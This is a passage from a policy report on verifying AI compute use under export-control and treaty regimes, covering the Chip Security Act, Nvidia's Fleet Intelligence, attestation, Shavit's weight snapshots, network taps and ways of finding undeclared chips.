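Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A version filed that August with the US House of Representatives (2025) would have required exported AI chips to have a location verification mechanism within a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

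By June, the wording was looser. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Republican sponsor offered for the annual defence bill, requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. These are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the Commerce Secretary adds. A chip moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission could therefore pass the test.

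Companies could use any of these mechanisms, if the Secretary's rules allow it:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary considers reliable;
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

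The second mechanism is a declaration. The company must verifiably certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. That is reasonable for a large US cloud company running its own data centre abroad, but a verifier would still need to check the certification, which would otherwise probably fall short of CSET's standard of security.

The deadlines run from the date the bill becomes law. If the President signed it on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to report to Congress by 29 July 2027, propose regulations by 27 September and issue a final rule by the end of the year. Under the bill, the final rule "may" require companies to report signs of tampering and to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in order, after a reasonable time for repairs. Making this optional is a weakness, because if companies did not have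 to report chips that do not respond to pings, BIS would lose the most useful information that pings produce.

The Secretary could also keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad, and require companies to supply the information. This record would be similar to the register of serial numbers that could have caught the small shipments through Malaysia and India.

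However, the bill may do little about stolen keys. It does not direct the Secretary to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, though it does not forbid this, so better protection for the key inside the chip may remain voluntary. Mechanisms must also be feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which probably excludes fingerprinting at first. The Secretary could require improved mechanisms later, after an assessment due within two years, and would have up to two more years to act on it. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first such requirement might not arrive until December 2030.

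The Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The House passed its version of the defence bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate version contained the Chip Security Act, and that the Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers without endorsing it. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final package. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported the next day that the bill had changed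 little. Congress had not yet released the final text or held a final vote, so a verifier should check the June wording against the enacted law before relying on any deadline or exception.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could meet part of such a requirement: Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that customers install on their servers. NVIDIA (2026) introduced it to developers in May as a way to monitor and optimise large numbers of chips. An open-source program reads data about each chip and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported before the release that the location feature would use communication delays to Nvidia's servers, the same principle as a ping.

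On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that during Commerce Department audits they can show which chips they have and where the chips are. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

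The requirement improves on the earlier voluntary arrangement. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, argued that a voluntary tool was unlikely to work against smuggling because operators could decline it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had already begun requiring the tool from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. But the announced requirement may not apply to trading companies that buy servers for resale, because they are not cloud providers.

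The tool also provides weaker evidence for older chips. TecnoAndroid reports that the tool works with three generations of Nvidia chips but includes cryptographic attestation, a signed report from the hardware, only for the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The oldest of the three, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200. For those chips, a location report from software on the operator's own server is little better than a declaration, unless Nvidia adds signed replies like those in the H100 prototype.

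Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. Tom's Hardware also reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. A verifier who is given a Fleet Intelligence report should therefore ask whether the chip signed it, which landmarks timed the reply, and how many of the operator's chips it omits.

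### The dispute over tracking

An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and might be infeasible, according to Eastland. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a 2025 Tech Policy Press critique, also argues that real-time tracking would not work at scale without vast infrastructure and international cooperation.

Newer evidence has weakened the claim of infeasibility. The H100 prototype works, and Nvidia is now requiring customers to install a location tool of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation says Nvidia has acknowledged that its chips can already transmit the necessary data. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the Act, based his original proposal on existing technology. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's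 *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. It is still fair to call the technology "untested" against smugglers, since Alphabet controls its own buildings and has no reason to fool its own system.

The security objection is that a tracking mechanism could give an attacker, or the US government, a way into customers' systems. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." and replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The June text is weaker, saying only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a block on use outside a permitted area, or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. This removes one legal basis for demanding such features but doesn't forbid a company from adding them.

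A ping needs none of them. The chip signs a number and sends it back, without revealing the customer's data or accepting commands. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power use and how busy each chip is, so customers have more reason to worry about it than about pings. Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence can't disable chips and that customers can inspect its code.

Customer trust is harder to secure through engineering. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and that Nvidia denies there are any. CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. Even buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia who trust the ping itself might reasonably dislike the US government having a record of where each of their chips is and who uses it.

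Supporters reply that those buyers would be worse off without location checks. CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS would then have to choose between broad export restrictions and large-scale smuggling. The June text supports this a little, because it calls for the Commerce Department to recommend more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but it does not guarantee any. Buyers would accept tracking more readily if BIS offered a definite benefit, such as faster licences for chips that regularly respond to location checks.

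Tech Policy Press argues more convincingly that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A verifier enforcing the November rule on remote access therefore needs the data centre's tenant records, even if the chips reply quickly enough to confirm their location.

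## Verifying what chips were used for

Tenant records show who rented a group of chips, but not what the tenant ran on them. A chip can provide some evidence of what it ran by signing a report about its software, using the same kind of secret key that signs replies to location checks. Saved records of the work can provide more evidence if the verifier recomputes part of the work and gets the same result.

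### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip sends a cryptographically signed report about its identity and the software it runs. The process has five steps:

1. The chipmaker fixes a secret key in the chip, as it does for location checks.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the chipmaker's signature and refuses to run any other firmware.
3. The system measures the software that it loads by computing a hash of it.
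4. The chip signs the measurements together with a new random number from the verifier, as in a ping.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

Suppose a regulator has approved a training program that counts its own operations. If the operator edits one line so that the program counts only half of them, the program's hash no longer matches the approved one. The operator can't send the old hash instead, because it doesn't have the signing key.

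A valid report is good evidence that a particular program started on a particular chip, but it doesn't show that the program was used lawfully, since the same approved program can train a permitted or a forbidden model, depending on the data. The measurement also covers only what the system loaded at launch, so the verifier learns about later code and data only if the approved software records them.

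A chip's attestation report contains no information about other chips. An operator could send valid reports from all 10,000 chips it declared while another 5,000 in a different building worked on the same model. Attestation can therefore help to show that declared uses happened as declared and, if the declared chips report continuously, that those chips did nothing else, but it can't reveal a hidden cluster.

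Today's attestation reports are also fairly basic. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes one such system, says that Nvidia's attestation lets a recipient confirm that a chip is a genuine Nvidia Hopper running in its confidential mode. A regulator would still need to know what the chip computed.

### Workload certificates

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. Cloud companies sell it as "confidential computing" to customers who don't want them to read their data.

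A regulator could use the same technology to get a workload certificate. The developer and the regulator would agree on a program that observes a training job from inside the protected area. When the job ends, the program would issue a signed statement, for example that the job used 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Ansari writes that a certificate might also support other claims, such as that the developer ran a particular safety test or did not train on a prohibited dataset. The regulator would not see the model or the data.

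A regulator could also use certificates to account for a cluster's time. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in a quarter and certificates cover 20 million of them. The other 1.6 million could produce about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. That is too little for a separate training run above the EU threshold, so the regulator could choose not to investigate those hours unless it suspected that the operator had combined them with time on chips elsewhere.

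Nobody offers such certificates for large training runs yet. One obstacle in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, was that the protected mode on AI chips did not support jobs spread across several chips. That has partly changed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models in protected mode on eight Nvidia B200 chips in one server, with encrypted links between them. They found these costs:

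- Running a finished model was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software, but 30–40% slower with some standard settings.
- Training on all eight chips was 10–13% slower, entirely because of encrypted traffic between the chips.
- Energy use did not rise, so a verifier could still compare a site's power draw with its declared chips.

If the training figure held for the 29-day run on 10,000 chips in the earlier examples, the run would take three or four days longer and cost about $1.4 million to $1.8 million more at $2 per chip-hour. The figure may not hold, because a run of that size also needs traffic between servers, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. They also assumed that the protected mode was secure, and their company, Confidential.ai, appears to have a commercial interest in the technology.

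The security of trusted execution environments is the bigger worry. Ansari recounts how researchers repeatedly found ways around SGX, Intel's older version, and warns that replacing an outdated encryption method built into hardware means replacing the hardware. Like the protection for location keys, these environments are meant to resist hostile software, not someone with physical access to the machine, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Attackers with physical access have defeated current protections. A cloud customer can rely on the cloud company's guards to keep such attackers away from the chips, but under a compute rule the guards work for the operator, which is the party under suspicion.

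### Shavit's weight snapshots

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumes that a determined operator can tamper with its chips and relies on inspectors to detect the tampering afterwards. His scheme uses the fact that a chip in a training run holds part of the model's weights (its adjustable parameters), which change at every step.

At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the work, saves a copy of the model weights in use and computes their hash. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it could load harmless weights just beforehand. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

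The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and complete copies of the model saved at intervals, known as checkpoints. An inspector later picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes of model weights stored on them. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to weights matching it exactly. A made-up transcript should fail, because different data or settings would almost certainly have produced different weights.

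The number of inspections looks manageable. For a developer with 100,000 H100 chips, Shavit calculates that checking 771 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Completing such a run in 30 days takes at least 3,800 chips at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips would hold at least one by the end of the run.

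Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of this size. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 (30 million H100-equivalents in total), inspectors would need to make 232,000 checks a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world's actual stock may already be approaching that size. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of 22 million. As the stock grows, the number of checks for a run of fixed size will keep rising.

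These figures apply to runs that use at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before crossing the threshold. A regulator that wants to catch runs just above 10^25 FLOP would therefore need to sample as if the threshold were half that, which takes about twice as many checks.

The scheme's main weakness is that nobody has proved that developers can't forge a transcript. Shavit built on proof-of-learning, a method for showing that someone really trained a model, and researchers had already found forgeries that passed its checks. His version is harder to secure, because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. He suggests several defences:

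- The developer must start every run from random weights generated from a short, known seed. It then can't disguise one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended.
- The developer commits to its data and settings before training by giving the verifier their hash. This doesn't work so well for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data as it goes.
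- The verifier keeps some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

AI chips are also used for other scientific work, and the firmware can't yet reliably identify which jobs are training. Shavit accepts that operators would have to exempt some chips until this is possible. The guarantee then covers only the chips the operator has agreed to include, and a developer that wanted to hide training would use the exempt ones.

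### Re-computing a sample

Repeating an entire training run to check a transcript would take as much computation as the run itself, so the verifier repeats only some of the segments between checkpoints. For each segment, it loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If 1% of the logged segments are false and the verifier draws 300 at random, the chance that none is false is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the verifier finds at least one false segment about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% are false, the same sample size finds one 26% of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 segments to reach 95%.

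The length of the segments determines the cost. For example, in a 30-day run on 10,000 chips that trains a model with 200 billion parameters, each checkpoint takes up about 3 terabytes, including the extra values that the software needs to resume training. The table is based on assumed prices of $20 per terabyte for disks and $2 per chip-hour.

| Segment length | Segments logged | Checkpoint storage | Re-computing 300 segments | Total |
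|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 43,200 | 130,000 TB, $2.6 million | 50,000 chip-hours, $0.1 million | $2.7 million |
| 5 minutes | 8,640 | 26,000 TB, $0.5 million | 250,000 chip-hours, $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| 10 minutes | 4,320 | 13,000 TB, $0.3 million | 500,000 chip-hours, $1.0 million | $1.3 million |

The original run cost $14.4 million, so even the cheapest option adds about 7% to the cost. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than 20%, and 7% falls between the two. Reusing the disks for later runs would reduce the overhead.

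Random sampling is likely to miss a false record confined to one segment. A developer could train for a week on forbidden data and log the whole change in the weights as a single five-minute segment. A random draw of 300 from 8,640 segments would include that segment only 3.5% of the time. The verifier should therefore also re-compute segments with unusually large weight changes. Snapshots stored on the chips would help too, because those from the hidden week would match nothing in the transcript.

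Developers are unlikely to give a verifier their weights and data, so Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript, then loads the real files into the cluster. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes and re-computes the chosen segments, and the verifier learns whether the segments passed.

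### Why honest results differ

When someone else repeats an honest developer's segment, the results may not match exactly, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions affects the rounding. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded back down. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs they process together (the batch size).

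*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of models that turn text into lists of numbers, found that changing the batch size altered the output by about 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 in 16-bit arithmetic on AI chips. These small differences can grow during training because each step builds on the last.

The verifier therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference between the logged and re-computed weights that it will accept. It could set this by repeating segments whose history it knows and measuring how much the results differ. If the tolerance is so tight that 0.1% of accurately logged segments fail, a developer that logs everything accurately still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 segments. Repeating each failed segment with the developer's exact software versions should resolve many of these failures. If the tolerance is too loose, the developer can hide small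 changes, perhaps including extra unreported work.

Some work may not need a tolerance for small numerical differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that trained language models almost always gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same. This was true even across different physical chips of the same model. The exceptions were some language models with compressed weights, whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

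If an operator logs those conditions, a verifier can demand an exact match. Only the batch size changes while a model is running, so the log needs one extra number for each pass through the model. Earlier work removed the effect of batch size by changing the software, which then ran about 20% slower. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need the same chips.

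Shavit expected hardware noise to make even two identical training runs diverge. Cankaya's results suggest this divergence may be avoidable, but he tested finished models rather than training, and he validated the full emulation on a model with only 4 billion parameters.

### Monitors fitted to existing data centres

Chips already in use may lack the firmware for snapshots or secure attestation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes attaching monitors to the network cables instead. He designed the system for rival states that don't trust each other's hardware.

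A monitor called a network tap copies all traffic entering or leaving a group of servers, typically a few hundred chips. It sends the verifier only hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier can later pick any of those hashes at random and challenge the operator to explain it. The check then goes as follows:

1. The operator brings the matching traffic into a sealed room inside the data centre, with a record of the model, software and batch size.
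2. At least three separate computers receive the same files. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
3. Each computer confirms that the files match the hashes, then repeats the work.
4. The computers compare their answers, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. The operator can see everything that leaves.

An operator that can't produce the traffic fails the check. If the recomputed output differs from the original, the cause may be a false record or a technical fault, so someone has to investigate.

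The system's main attraction is how quickly it could be installed. Cankaya aims to do this within weeks or months, using parts that mostly exist already, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Network taps are common elsewhere. For example, the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator used 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic.

These are targets for a system that nobody has built, and Cankaya lists many open problems, including how to install the taps securely and power them. The design suits running finished models better than training, because a finished model's requests and answers pass through a relatively slow outside connection. During training, chips exchange far more data over internal links, so a verifier would have to tap those links or treat the whole cluster as one monitored unit.

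An operator could also try to get data past the taps, for instance by radio or over the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second rather than eliminate them. This requires sensors, shielding and guards, so the system reduces the need for visits but not for physical security.

The design collects much more than a regulator needs to check compliance with the EU threshold. Cankaya wants to identify every pass through a model because he thinks knowing total FLOP wouldn't be enough to check compliance with a treaty on how states use AI. Job logs and a sample of training segments would probably be enough to check only whether a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

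Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room, because they would let the operator show that a computation was correct without revealing the model. In one test, a single chip took 803 seconds to produce a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that at that rate, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. Larger models would take longer, and the problem of matching the chips' exact rounding inside a proof is still unsolved.

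### Meters, licences and FlexHEG

Chipmakers could also build the check into new chips. A compute meter counts operations as the chip performs them. A licence adds a limit on that count, and a chip that reaches the limit stops or slows down until an authority renews the licence. One proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

Suppose each licence allows 5 × 10^20 FLOP. A chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second uses that up in about 14 days. With one licence each, 10,000 chips can perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, before they need new licences. But 20,000 chips could reach the threshold on their first licences. The authority therefore has to know which chips are working on the same model, and it cannot learn this from a simple counter on each chip.

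Ansari compares three designs:

- **Existing counters.** Adapting the H100's debugging counters would be the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat. Confidential computing may get in the way too, because Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's detailed profiling tools switch themselves off in protected mode.
- **Thousands of small security blocks.** Each block controls part of the chip and stops it when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but all of them lie exposed across the chip. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave room for good protection against attacks that measure power use or disturb the voltage.
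- **Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG).** A separate guarantee processor sits with the AI chip inside a protected enclosure and monitors all instructions and data that pass in and out. If someone breaks in, it erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip.

Because a guarantee processor would have access to the traffic between chips, it could add up the compute for a whole training run without counting the same work twice. It could also record hashes of the training data, or certify that certain operations did not happen. Petrie and colleagues, who developed the proposal, are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early ones may have weaker security and support only simple rules. Nobody has published how much passing everything through a second processor would slow a chip. The enclosure is also a single point of failure, although designers can concentrate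 their protection there.

Ansari suggests starting with existing counters for domestic rules and cooperative operators, and developing enclosed designs for agreements between states. That seems sensible as long as regulators don't assume the counters are secure against an operator who controls the firmware.

### Ansari's feasibility ratings

Ansari rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented version and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

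| Mechanism | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with commercial trusted execution environments | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Workload certificates | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's scheme | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
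| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically | Speculative |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Workload certificates may deserve a slightly better rating now that protected mode works across eight chips, though eight is far fewer than 10,000. The list does not include network taps on existing data centres. Baker and colleagues say these can be retrofitted but still face technical, logistical and security problems. They expect that states could evade both on-chip and attached monitors until research makes substantial progress.

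### Tamper-evident hardware

Ansari argues that verifiers don't need perfectly tamper-proof chips, which may never exist. He divides attackers into three groups. Commercial companies will mostly try to change software or exploit bugs in it, and signed firmware can largely prevent this. Well-funded criminal or private groups can also attack some chips physically, for example by measuring power use to extract a key. States can take chips apart in specialist laboratories, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive.

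For companies and private groups, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. For states, Ansari wants tamper-evident hardware, so that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. He compares this with IAEA inspections, which aim to detect violations.

Larger runs are easier to detect by sampling. An operator concealing a run on 1,000 of its 10,000 chips may have to tamper with all 1,000, and an inspector who examines 29 chips at random would then have a 95% chance of picking at least one tampered chip. Shavit makes a similar argument, noting that most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

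The argument has two gaps. An attacker who extracts a key by measuring power use from outside may leave no mark, and a state could tamper with a whole production run at the factory, before the chips are sealed. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain attack the more serious threat from states. Tamper evidence is also useless without inspectors, so a regulator can't use it to save money on visits.

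### Objections from operators and governments

Operators worry that verification will expose models, customers' data or business plans. Hashes, trusted clusters and protected areas reduce the exposure considerably, and a certificate of total FLOP reveals much less than an auditor's access to job logs. But Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, and the weakest point is probably the equipment that does the checking. In the MIRI design, the verifier supplies the computer that handles the operator's secrets in the sealed room. A rigged computer could leak one bit with each deliberate wrong answer, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

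Protected mode slows chips only slightly when they run finished models. The slowdown in training is more serious for a company racing its competitors, though a rule that applied to all of them would remove much of the disadvantage. Snapshots also slow training, since one paused chip can hold up every other chip in the run. Shavit proposes taking them as rarely as the sampling allows.

**Trust in the chipmaker.** A report signed with a key from Nvidia is reliable only if Nvidia's hardware and key management are secure. A US regulator might accept that, but China would have good reason not to, since the US government could pressure the company to build in a weakness. One response is to publish the design of the part that holds the key. Shavit notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt an open design called Caliptra. Outsiders can check an open design, but not whether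 the factory followed it. Cankaya's approach, which compares results from computers supplied by different parties, is better suited to rival states but more expensive and further from use.

An authority that can refuse to renew a chip's licence can remotely shut down other people's data centres. Importing countries could fear that the United States would use this power in a trade dispute, or that hackers would steal the licensing key. The best reply so far is to require approval from several governments, but Ansari reports that nobody has worked out in detail how this would operate, including what happens when one government doesn't respond. The IAEA, which supporters often cite as a model, has no power to shut down a reactor remotely.

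The objection applies to licensing and off-switches, but not to signed reports, weight snapshots, network taps or pings, which give a verifier no control over the chip. A regulator that only needs to know how much compute a developer used can leave out the off-switch, and foreign buyers would probably be more willing to accept a mechanism that only measures use.

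## Searching for undeclared compute

Most of the checks described so far start from a site or chip that the verifier already knows about. An undeclared data centre has no tenant records to request and no registered chips to ping. Even if an inspector samples 300 chips at a declared site and becomes very confident about that site, the sample won't reveal undeclared chips in a warehouse ten kilometres away. Finding undeclared compute is subgoal 2.B in the scheme of Baker and colleagues, which covers both hidden data centres and chips scattered over many places. To find either, a verifier needs evidence that doesn't come from the operator.

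### Supply-chain accounting

Every chip comes from a factory, so a regulator can start with the number sold, subtract the chips that have left the country or broken, and compare the result with what operators declare. Any difference is undeclared compute, a mistake in the figures, or both. The ledger below is for one country, and all its figures are assumed for illustration.

| Entry | Chips | Possible error |
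|---|---|---|
| Sold into the country | 1,000,000 | ±20,000 |
| Resold abroad | −100,000 | ±20,000 |
| Broken or scrapped | −50,000 | ±15,000 |
| Should be in the country | 850,000 | ±32,000 |
| Declared by operators | 820,000 | |
| Unexplained | 30,000 | ±32,000 |

If the three errors are independent, they combine to about 32,000 chips (the square root of the sum of their squares). If they are all in the same direction, the total could be wrong by 55,000. The 30,000 unexplained chips could therefore be three hidden clusters of 10,000 or an accounting mistake. To detect a single hidden cluster of 10,000, the regulator would have to cut all three errors by about 70%.

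Chipmakers' sales figures are probably the most reliable, because few companies make advanced chips. Resale figures become less reliable with each new owner. Scrap figures are the easiest to abuse, since an operator that scraps 5,000 chips and reports 15,000 has hidden a cluster of 10,000. Regulators should ask for the serial numbers of scrapped chips and inspect a sample before a recycler shreds them.

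As the total number of chips grows, the same percentage error in that total can hide more of them. The world stock is an estimated 22 million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error could hide 22 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

A ledger for a single company can be much more precise. US officials noticed that the number of chips Megaspeed imported did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres, Tom's Hardware reports. A 2% error in 136,000 imported chips would be about 2,700 chips, far below the roughly 50,000 missing from Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites. A buyer could avoid such an obvious gap by ordering through twenty companies that each account for a small part of the total.

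### Chip registries

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, current owner and location, and the owner updates the entry after every sale or move. Several proposals for international agreements include registries. One by Ramiah and colleagues, cited by Ansari, proposes a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines registries with limits on operations and offline licences.

With a registry, the regulator in the example would have a list of the 30,000 unexplained chips and the last known owner of each. It could ask those owners to produce the chips or show who bought them. But a registry doesn't show where a missing chip is, and an owner can sell a chip and leave it registered in its own name, so inspectors still have to check a sample. The registry also leaves out chips sold before it began, unless their owners come forward.

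The chipmaker, a government or an international body could keep the registry. A chipmaker could start soonest, but it would be policing its own customers. A government can punish owners who fail to report a sale. The US Commerce Department would be the natural choice for exported chips, and the Chip Security Act would let it keep such a record, though only for chips abroad. Rival states would presumably want an international keeper, but each would then have to let outsiders see how much computing power it owns. An agreement could limit this by keeping each country's entries sealed until someone finds a suspicious chip, but then the keeper couldn't use the registry to look for gaps.

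### Power, heat and satellite images

Ten thousand chips draw 14 megawatts, and a power company normally has to plan a connection that large, so its records can show a large new site that no operator has declared. According to Ansari, a verifier can use energy monitoring to detect large clusters and roughly estimate how many operations they perform, and infrared images to find undeclared data centres by their heat.

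Smaller sites are much harder to find this way. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022. Training it used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is enough to power about 107 of the chips in these examples, and many ordinary commercial buildings use more electricity.

Ansari does not say how small a site infrared images can detect, and found no published false alarm rate for power-based tests. Some false alarms would be tolerable where inspectors have a right of entry. If a country has 2,000 other industrial sites and a satellite screen wrongly flags 5% of them, inspectors get 100 false leads. At $20,000 a visit, they could rule out all 100 for $2 million. If the sites were abroad and inspectors had no right to enter them, all 100 leads would remain unresolved.

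Satellite images are most useful during construction, when a new substation, rows of cooling units and backup generators are visible. They help little if an operator moves chips into a building that already uses a lot of power. At a steelworks that draws 100 megawatts, a cluster of 10,000 chips would add 14% to the power draw, which the owner could explain as a new furnace. An operator could also generate its own electricity, as the Texas data centres with on-site turbines do, but it would then need fuel deliveries and usually an air permit. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their main methods, which seems right for any operator that expects to be monitored.

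### Purchase records and loan documents

Paperwork can reveal holdings far too small for a satellite to detect. C4ADS found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for four A100 chips at a state research institute and a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s.

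Lenders' records can also reveal undeclared compute, because a borrower has to describe its collateral. Bloomberg found a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips in Shanghai through documents for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), according to GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*. A second system, a GB200 server, appeared in papers for a 90-million-yuan deal. How either system reached China remains unknown.

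These finds show that investigators can detect a handful of chips, but give little indication of how likely detection is. C4ADS would have missed a contract for "computing equipment", for example. Chinese buyers may also have had little reason to hide the purchases, since they were breaking an American rule rather than a Chinese one. A developer hiding a training run from its own government would be more careful.

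### Lava's scan of exposed chips

In 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found restricted chips through a monitoring program that their operators had left open to the internet. The program, Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, publishes each chip's temperature, memory use and workload at a web address for the operator's own systems to collect. The data also includes the chip's exact model and a unique identifier. None of the addresses Lava found required a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

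Across four scans between March and May, Lava found more than 12,000 chips on just over 2,000 servers belonging to nearly 300 organisations. On 22 October it reported that 4,724 Nvidia chips were on internet addresses mapped to China, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). These included 374 Blackwell chips, including 32 B300s, which need a US licence for export to China. Two weeks earlier, Help Net Security had put the Chinese total at 1,967. Neither account explains the difference, so the total is somewhat uncertain.

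Lava cautioned that the location of an internet address "is not definitive", because an operator can route traffic through China while its hardware is elsewhere. It also said the finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred". Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* nonetheless calls the chips illegal and states that they are in China Telecom's network. Lava's post does not name the carrier. The link to China Telecom comes from press reports, and a telecom company's addresses may belong to its customers.

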